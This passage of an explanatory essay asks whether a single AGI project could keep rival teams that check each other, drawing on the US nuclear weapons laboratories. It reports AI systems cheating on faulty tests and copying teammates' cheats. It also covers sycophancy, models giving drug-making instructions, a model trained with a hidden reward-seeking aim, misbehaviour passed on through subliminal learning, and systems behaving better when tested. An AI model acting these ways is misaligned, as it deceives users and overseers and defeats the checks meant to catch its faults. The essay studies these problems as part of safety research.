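- The teams need comparable skill. A weak critic with a fresh approach may do as well as a strong one on paper, but only if the designers take the criticism seriously. Snezhinsk had comparable skill from the start, and Livermore did not.
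- The reviewers need all the data, including the results that embarrass the other team. Otherwise they can only check whether its conclusions follow from what it chose to show them. This is mostly common sense, though it is also why Congress gave the reviewing laboratory access to every American test record.
- They should use different methods. This condition has the strongest support, because it follows from the mathematics and because Knight and Leveson's students shared so many mistakes without sharing any work. Separate buildings and separate managers are not enough.
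- The second team needs a budget that does not depend on pleasing the first team or on winning the next contract. The evidence here is mainly the behaviour of Livermore, which oversold some of its ideas when it needed customers. But a guaranteed budget can also make a team lazy, so somebody has to check whether its reviews are any good.
- Somebody outside both teams must be able to settle disputes, and must understand the work well enough to do it. A nuclear test used to do much of this. Without one, the referee can order a new experiment that the two teams predict in advance, or delay a decision until they have explained why their answers differ. A referee who simply splits the difference will be wrong whenever one team is right.

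## How could one AGI project hold rival teams?

The University of California ran both Los Alamos and Livermore from 1952 until 2006, and one federal agency at a time paid for their warhead work, yet the two laboratories were rivals throughout. A single AGI project might therefore be able to keep two teams that compete or check each other's work. It would have to copy whatever kept the laboratories apart, some of which is hard to copy.

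### What kept the laboratories apart

The laboratories are almost 900 miles apart. Each has its own director, who cannot give orders to the other laboratory's scientists, and each hires its own staff and writes its own computer codes. They also had different military customers, and members of Congress from California and New Mexico each had a laboratory in their own state to defend.

Both laboratories survived their defeats. Livermore stayed open after its early test failures, and Los Alamos, which lost the competition to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, now has almost twice Livermore's weapons budget. Scientists who expect to keep their jobs after a defeat can more easily admit a fault in their own design.

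Closing a laboratory was also too big a decision for anyone inside the programme. The 1995 proposal to move most of Livermore's weapons work went to President Clinton.

### What an AGI project would have to copy

The table shows what each of these features, and two others that helped the laboratories check each other, would look like in an AGI project. A training run is the long computation in which an AI model learns from data, and an evaluation is a test of what the model can do or how it behaves.

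| At the weapons laboratories | In a single AGI project |
|---|---|
| Separate directors | Two team heads, neither of whom can overrule the other |
| Separate sites and staff | Separate offices and hiring, with limits on moving between teams |
| Separate computer codes | Separate training runs and evaluations |
| Access to each other's nuclear test data | Access to each other's models, training records and failed tests |
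| Different military customers and allies in Congress | Different government agencies that want different things from AI |
| Survival after losing a contest | A guaranteed share of computing power for several years |
| A yearly letter that reaches the president unaltered | A report from each team head to an authority above the project head |

Rival teams can easily be given separate offices and hiring, but independent access to computing power is harder to arrange. A team can't train or test a model without chips, so a project head who controlled them could shut a team down without announcing it. A guaranteed budget would not help much if every chip was already in use, so each team would need a reserved share of the project's data centres.

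The weapons laboratories' variety of customers may be the hardest feature to copy. The armed services wanted different weapons, so a laboratory that lost one contest could look for another buyer. An AGI project might have only one important customer, probably the president, and two teams trying to please the same person may make the same promises. The government could attach one team to the Defense Department and the other to the agencies that fund science and medicine, but this would help only if these customers wanted different systems.

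*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a civilian board of technical experts as the authority above the project head. Congress would authorize the board to approve or refuse large training runs and the use of new models inside the project. A model could pass certain checkpoints only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a way for staff to object, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power stations. Employees who thought the project was taking a dangerous step could put their case to a small panel, ideally of people outside their chain of command. They could stay anonymous by sending a representative, and could appeal if the panel ruled against them.

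This would protect a worried individual, but a rival team would need something stronger. Its head would need the right to report to the board on the other team's system, without the project head being able to edit the report. The board would also have to see the evidence for itself. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the board the same access to data centres, information and staff as the project's on-site contractors. The board might have to fight for that access, as the weapons programme's safety board has.

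### A competitor or an assessor

An AGI project could copy either the laboratories' design competitions or INWAP, in which each laboratory assesses the other's warheads. In a competition, the second team would train its own system. Under an arrangement like INWAP, the second team would have full access to the developers' system and assess it independently, but would not have a system of its own.

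The developers would first write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The assessor would then get the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the training data, and the records of tests that went badly. It would run its own tests and build its own safety case from the evidence instead of grading the developers' version.

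Suppose the developers say their model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon because they removed the relevant knowledge during training. A reviewer with only the powers a red team had in 2007 could ask how they know, but an assessor could train a copy of the model a little further and see whether the knowledge came back.

A full competitor would cost far more. Take a project with $100 billion a year to spend. Every figure in this example is invented.

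| Invented budget, $ billion a year | One team | Two full competitors | Developer and assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the first team | 85 | 40 | 80 |
| Computing power for the second team | 0 | 40 | 4 |
| All staff | 10 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Sites and security | 5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose that the project's computing power quadruples every year and that progress depends on nothing else. A team with 40 instead of 85 would be about six and a half months behind where it would have been on its own. With an assessor, the developers would have 80 instead of 85 and would fall behind by only about 16 days.

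The project could make the second team smaller. If the first team had 60 for computing power and the second had 20, the first would lose about three months. But the second team would be about nine and a half months behind the first, so its discoveries might concern a kind of model the first team had already replaced.

The example gives the assessor 5 per cent of the budget, in line with the estimates of Livermore's share of weapons spending. But Livermore's scientists stay in practice by designing warheads, so the assessor would probably need to train some medium-sized models of its own.

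A competitor can also do things that an assessor can't. If the first system turns out to have a serious fault, the project can use the competitor's system instead. If the first system's developers say a safeguard is impossible, a competitor that has already built it can prove them wrong. An assessor can mostly just tell the project to stop, which its head may not want to hear.

The project could also have both teams start from the same base model and develop it separately. This would save most of the money, but both teams would inherit any fault in the base model.

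### Should there be a single project at all?

Most people who argue about centralising AGI development have paid little attention to rivalry inside the project. In 2024 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. Hadshar and Davidson thought it very unclear whether a single project would be good or bad, but their best guess was that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power.

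Hadshar and Davidson argue that with no competing project, fewer people would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. They also say that competitors have an incentive to scrutinise each other's systems. Two rival teams inside one project might partly solve the problem, but Hadshar and Davidson don't suggest this. They mention teams inside a single project only as a reason why racing might continue.

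Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a single project's internal checks would last. Such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the project could abandon them. The weapons laboratories are a partial counterexample, because keeping both was also a matter of policy, and that policy has lasted since 1952. But neither laboratory could have used its warheads to escape the government's control, and Hadshar and Davidson worry about a project powerful enough to ignore its overseers.

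Forethought later published notes on an AGI project run by several countries. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes them as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications. The main proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is modelled on Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, and the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. The author tentatively favoured the plan but had become more hesitant about it by the time it came out.

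Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* does not discuss rival teams, but its plan allows them, because the project would hire "one or more companies" to develop AGI. The draft treaty requires a two-thirds majority to choose a company, so the United States could not make that choice alone. If the same rule applied to dropping a company, a second contractor would have some protection.

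Advocates of a government project want one for different reasons. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted to win a race and did not propose that rival teams check each other. In an October 2026 column, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman objects to leaving such a dangerous technology in the hands of oligarchs. A government could nationalise two AI companies without merging them, which would give it something rather like Los Alamos and Livermore.

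Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise. She wants a separate team for each line of safety research because nobody knows which will work. Teams could merge if one idea looked especially promising. She also proposes an internal audit team to find weaknesses in the project's safety methods, and another team to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Her seven safety features do not include a rival developer. The audit team comes closest to an assessor, and could become one if it had enough computing power to redo the developers' work.

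Some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Pace is certainly one large difference. A 14-month assessment may be acceptable for a warhead that has been in service for decades, but AI companies often replace their best models within months, so an AI assessor would have to work much faster than the weapons laboratories do.

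### Computing power, theft and racing

The most obvious objection to a full competitor is that it would divide the project's computing power and could slow the work. A six-month delay could matter a great deal if another country was close behind. But a single project would probably begin by pooling the resources of several companies. If four equal companies merged and the project split their computing power evenly between two teams, each team would still have twice as much as one company had before.

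A second team also gives thieves another target. Hadshar and Davidson note that some of the risk of theft grows with the number of projects and some with the number of people and buildings. Two full competitors would increase both. If each team had a 5 per cent chance of having its model stolen in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 10 per cent. A single team can be infiltrated too, as Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project's only bomb laboratory.

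An assessor would add less risk, because its staff could bring their own tools to the developers' data centre and the weights would never have to leave. But more people would have access to the model, and the assessor would produce a list of the model's weaknesses that would be valuable to an enemy.

Two competitors might also race each other. An AI team that feared losing its computing power might promise too much, as Livermore sometimes did, or skip tests. A single project has an advantage over separate companies here because, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, it could set one standard for when development must pause, so the less careful team would gain nothing by choosing a weaker one. The project could also guarantee both teams their computing power, whichever finished first. As with INWAP, neither team would then lose money over the result, but teams with nothing at stake may also make less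 effort.

Rival teams would also add a danger that hardly arises with warheads. A faulty warhead design does nothing until somebody builds it, but a sufficiently capable AI system might do harm while its developers were still testing it. Two competing teams would train two such systems, giving the project two chances to make a disastrous mistake. The second team might catch a danger that the first had missed, but this would help only if it did so in time. An assessor would criticize the first team's work without training another system. For that reason, and because it costs less, an assessor looks like the better choice for most projects.

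### The merger of Brain and DeepMind

All of these arrangements depend on the project head leaving the second team alone. Google, for example, had two leading AI laboratories for nine years and then merged them. It started Google Brain in California in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. Each had its own leader and style of research, and by 2022 both DeepMind and the research division that included Brain were developing large language models.

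This duplication helped to reveal at least one expensive mistake. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers reported that developers, including themselves, had been making language models too large and training them on too little text. Their new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and outperformed their earlier model with 280 billion. About a week later, Google's research division announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on little more than half as much text as Chinchilla. The next version, PaLM 2, was smaller and was trained on much more text.

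This was closer to the weapons laboratories' disagreement over plutonium's equation of state than to peer review, because DeepMind had not reviewed PaLM. DeepMind also published its result, so Google might have learned the same lesson even if it had not owned DeepMind.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google seemed to be behind. On 20 April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the AI laboratories Brain and DeepMind would merge into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Pichai expected the combined team to make faster progress with Google's computing power. No law or separate funding protected either laboratory from the merger.

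The merger may well have been good for Google, whose models are now among the best in the world. Nobody outside the company can tell which mistakes two separate laboratories would have caught since then. But Google still had competitors that could embarrass it, while a single AGI project that merged its two teams would have none left in its own country.

A government project would face the same temptation to merge its teams if a foreign rival seemed to be catching up. The temptation would be strongest when everyone was in a hurry and mistakes were most likely. Congress could make a merger harder by giving each team its own budget for several years and requiring a board vote before anyone closed or combined them. Someone other than the project head could appoint the second team's leader. These rules would work only while Congress and the president wanted to enforce them, a point Hadshar and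 Davidson make about policy.

### What exists in December 2026

There is no public sign of a single American AGI project as of early December 2026. The Genesis Mission is the closest, but the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a scientific platform. It supported 297 projects in its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). It also relies on rival companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are contributing AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026).

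In October President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". It is a task force to coordinate federal policy, not a project to build AGI, and it will report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The government has come closer to centralising one dangerous kind of AI research. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

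The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked both companies to pause this research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to a summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed. The joint statement did not announce a pause. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

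It is unclear whether the "small team" would be one group for both companies or one at each. The two rivals had been studying the problem separately, so the government could see where their results agreed. A single group would end that useful comparison. (It is not clear from the joint statement whether they found the same weaknesses.) Two groups answering to the NSA would be more like the weapons laboratories.

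The NSA may already be doing some of an assessor's work. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The tests are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how good they are or who checks them.

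## Would rival AI teams make different mistakes?

Nobody has published figures for how often Los Alamos and Livermore miss the same errors. Language models are easier to study, because researchers can ask hundreds of models thousands of questions with known answers and count the mistakes they share. Models share many mistakes, even when rival companies built them.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. It covered 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 349 models on about 12,000 questions from another. On the first leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so models guessing at random would have agreed a third of the time, but they agreed 60 per cent of the time. On the second,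 where most questions had nine wrong options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

This measure differs from the correlation r in the earlier formula, which concerns whether two teams miss the same errors at all. Both matter to a reviewer. When two models are wrong in different ways, the reviewer can tell from their disagreement that at least one is mistaken, but comparing them doesn't help when they are wrong in the same way.

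If the two teams in the earlier case, which each miss 20 per cent of errors with r at 0.5, were models answering 1,000 questions, each would get 200 wrong, and both would be wrong on 120 of the same questions. If they gave the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of those 120, comparing the models would leave 72 mistakes hidden. It would expose the first model's other 128 mistakes, although somebody would still have to work out the right answers. If they gave the same wrong answer to only a third of the 120, 40 mistakes would stay hidden.

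Switching to another company's model helps less than one might hope. On the second leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with different developers and different basic architectures still gave the same wrong answer to about 40 per cent of the questions they both missed. Sharing a developer raised that figure by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8.

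Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than weak ones did. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the test questions. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6 per cent of the questions in the test behind the first leaderboard contained errors. If the official answer is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer will be counted as making the same mistake.

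Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more careful measure. They first calculated how often two models would agree by chance. Two independent models that are each right 80 per cent of the time will both be right on 64 per cent of questions and both wrong on 4 per cent, so their results match on 68 per cent. If the results actually match on 84 per cent, that is halfway from 68 to 100, which gives a score of 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this score equals r. Goel and colleagues then refined it to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to allow for how confident each model was.

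Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained only a little of this trend, and its main cause is unclear. One possible explanation is that progress first removes the mistakes peculiar to one model and leaves the common ones, as Knight and Leveson suspected of software.

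Similarity also affects how one model judges another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models gave 71 per cent to a much smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent to one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model was more accurate. If a project used one model to check another, the checker might therefore approve the errors they shared.

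All these models are far weaker than today's, and a multiple-choice test is a poor stand-in for judging whether an AI system is safe. Models seem to differ more when they have to weigh one principle against another. Anthropic described more than 300,000 scenarios that forced such choices. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did models from the same company. The researchers used these differences to find contradictions and ambiguities in the written rules that a company gives its models, much as people can use a good rival's objection to find a fault in their work.

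### One base model, one computer code

If two AI teams start from the same base model, errors the model learned during its first, much longer training can end up in both systems, even if each team fine-tunes it differently (trains it further on a smaller set of examples). These errors would also be harder to find than one in a shared physics code, because a physicist can read the code line by line, while a base model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote.

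In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, to display a trait such as a love of owls while it wrote unrelated material like lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on that material. The student often picked up the trait, although the material never mentioned it. In one experiment, the share of the student's answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12 to 60 per cent. A teacher trained to misbehave also passed on some of its misbehaviour, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

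The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. If two teams in a project use the same base model, and the second trains its system on text from the first team's system, the second system might therefore inherit a fault that no human reader could find in the text.

It is unclear how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added numbers and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. The paper concentrates on models with public weights because OpenAI, whose models reliably showed the effect, does not give details of its fine-tuning methods. If this explanation is right, a project could avoid this hidden inheritance by fine-tuning in another way, but its two teams would still share the base model's ordinary faults.

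### What rivals found in each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried something like a small, public version of INWAP. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results together in August. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. But Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

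Anthropic also found that nearly every model from both companies was prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. People could still recognise this fault, even though both companies had built it into their systems. Errors shared by two AI systems are therefore less dangerous than errors shared by the people who check them.

The exercise was much shallower than a real INWAP assessment. The companies relaxed some safeguards for each other, but neither handed over its model's weights or training data.

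Anthropic had shown earlier that year how much this kind of access matters. In what it called an auditing game, one team trained a model with the hidden aim of giving whatever answers the scoring system in its training would reward, including those rewarded by mistake. Four other teams, which did not know the aim, had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed.

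Four teams are too few for statistics, but the method could be very useful to an AGI project because the organisers knew the right answer. Reviewers of warheads cannot count the faults they have missed. An AI project could plant faults in a model, give it to two teams separately, and count how many faults each team missed and how many both missed. These counts would give rough values of q, the chance that a team misses an error, and of r. Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones, so these values might overstate how good the reviewers are.

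Outside specialists sometimes get better access than rivals do. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, began testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions, some with safeguards removed. An early version, tested without the separate filters that screen for dangerous biology, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused more often. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings after four days, and the company supplied a corrected version that refused every request in the test.

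The model had always refused these requests when all its safeguards were on, so the testers had found a flaw in a backup safeguard. But they found it in time for OpenAI to fix it before the release. They completed the whole assessment in less than a month, whereas INWAP's yearly cycle at Los Alamos runs from April to December.

This access depends on the company's goodwill. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. By contrast, the dual validation teams that review American warheads have a legal right to all the inspection and test data.

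### METR and the missing evidence

In the autumn of 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. A small team spent 11 weeks on the question, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been until October 2025. This rough estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

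METR questioned parts of Anthropic's assessments of its own risks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small, badly framed staff survey. METR's November review of the next report, from August, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on the models it expected to build, not those it had.

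The public can check little of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR at least kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

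A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the evidence but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

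METR is more like JASON than Livermore, because it is independent and expert but does not build leading AI models. A rival company could probably learn more from the evidence, but it is the kind of organisation Anthropic would least want to share it with. Los Alamos and Livermore can see each other's test records because the government owns both laboratories and all the records. Two teams within a single AGI project could likewise review each other's work more deeply than competing companies can, because neither team would be giving secrets to a business rival.

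### Could AI reviewers be the second team?

Experienced human reviewers are scarce, and AI companies move too fast to wait for them. A project might therefore ask AI systems to do much of the second team's work.

Part of that work is deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could recognise good proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals to which the researchers had confidently given clearly different scores. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would have done so 77 per cent of the time.

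With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. Two other leading models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance. The researchers' choices are opinions, and a model that disagreed with them may sometimes have been right, but a project that relied on AI reviewers would need a reason to believe the models were right in those cases.

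Talking seems to have helped the human researchers. Before their discussions they agreed with members of another pair only 53 per cent of the time. Afterwards, on the judgements they felt strongly about, they agreed 68 per cent of the time. Since the comparison was with people in a different discussion, they had not merely talked each other round. (Some of the gain came from dropping the judgements they were unsure of.)

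AI reviewers may lose their independence if they can see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code that passed the faulty test. Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone.

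In teams, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Vaid blamed a sentence that appeared only in the teams' instructions. It told agents that a solution would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When he added the sentence to the instructions for agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Copying made cheating much more common. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

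Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports an experiment in which 59 of 172 agents cheated even though a reviewing AI rejected almost every cheat. It also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, so the choice of model matters a lot.

The set-up may also matter. For *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on the project 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either. An agent that leaves other people's faults alone does little harm as a colleague but is useless as a reviewer.

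A project that used AI reviewers could at least choose models from several developers and have them work without seeing one another's conclusions. Copies of one model would be cheap and fast, but they would tend to miss the same errors, however many the project ran.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A reviewer also has to be able to report a problem without losing their job. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

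The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot settle this, because they cannot see what the researchers passed on or what the investigation found. A company needs to protect its secrets, but an outside reviewer needs the company's staff to speak frankly. If it is unclear what employees may tell a reviewer, cautious ones will say less than they are allowed to.

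The weapons laboratories have only partly solved this problem. The law protects a laboratory director who gives the president or Congress an unwelcome view of the stockpile, but the scientists below the director depend on the director's support. Roy Woodruff lacked that support when he wanted to correct Teller's letters about the X-ray laser.

If two teams had separate heads, a dissenter who fell out with one head could apply to the other, who might be glad to hear what was wrong with the rival system. In a project with one team and no competitors, a dismissed researcher might have to leave the field.

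### What can settle a dispute?

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a computer must take to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. Computer scientists had for years assumed it in proofs that other problems were hard. OpenAI released its proof, which a program called Lean had checked step by step. Anthropic posted its own refutation, whose central algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October.

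It was interesting that two companies got the same result, but nobody needed the second proof to believe the first. A sceptic can run the checker without trusting OpenAI or consulting Anthropic, though someone still has to make sure that the statement in Lean means the same thing as the original hypothesis. Before October many experts shared the same mistaken belief, and asking more of them would not have revealed the mistake. The proof revealed it regardless of how many people had been wrong, just as a nuclear test could reveal a fault that both laboratories had missed.

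Disputes about AI safety vary a lot in how close they come to this.

| Question | What can settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new warhead design work? (before 1992) | A nuclear test | How it behaves in other conditions |
| Does an old warhead still work? (since 1992) | A director's judgement from inspections, experiments and simulations | Any mistake that both laboratories share |
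| Is a theorem true? | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |
| Did the auditors find a planted fault? | The team that planted it | Whether natural faults are as easy to find |
| Does a model refuse a list of dangerous requests? | Running the model | Requests that nobody thought of |
| Which safety proposal is better? | Researchers' opinions, until somebody does the research | Any mistake that the researchers share |
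| Will a system more capable than its testers do what people want? | Nothing that anyone has yet before the system is in use | Whether its good behaviour in tests will last |

The last question is hard for several reasons. A capable system may notice that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Its work may be too complicated for the testers to judge. And they cannot safely test the case they care about most, in which the system has enough power to do serious harm, because they might not get a second attempt.

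Los Alamos and Livermore have been in a similar position since nuclear testing stopped. AI developers are better off in one way, because they can run the actual system millions of times, while the laboratories cannot detonate a warhead. But the warheads in the stockpile are close to designs that worked in tests in Nevada, while a new AI system may be able to do things that no earlier system could.

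Two AI teams that disagreed about such a system would have to argue from indirect evidence. Each could predict how weaker models would behave in a new experiment, and a referee could give more weight to the team with the better record. This would expose a careless team. It would work less well if both teams' methods were sound for every model up to the first one that could deceive them.
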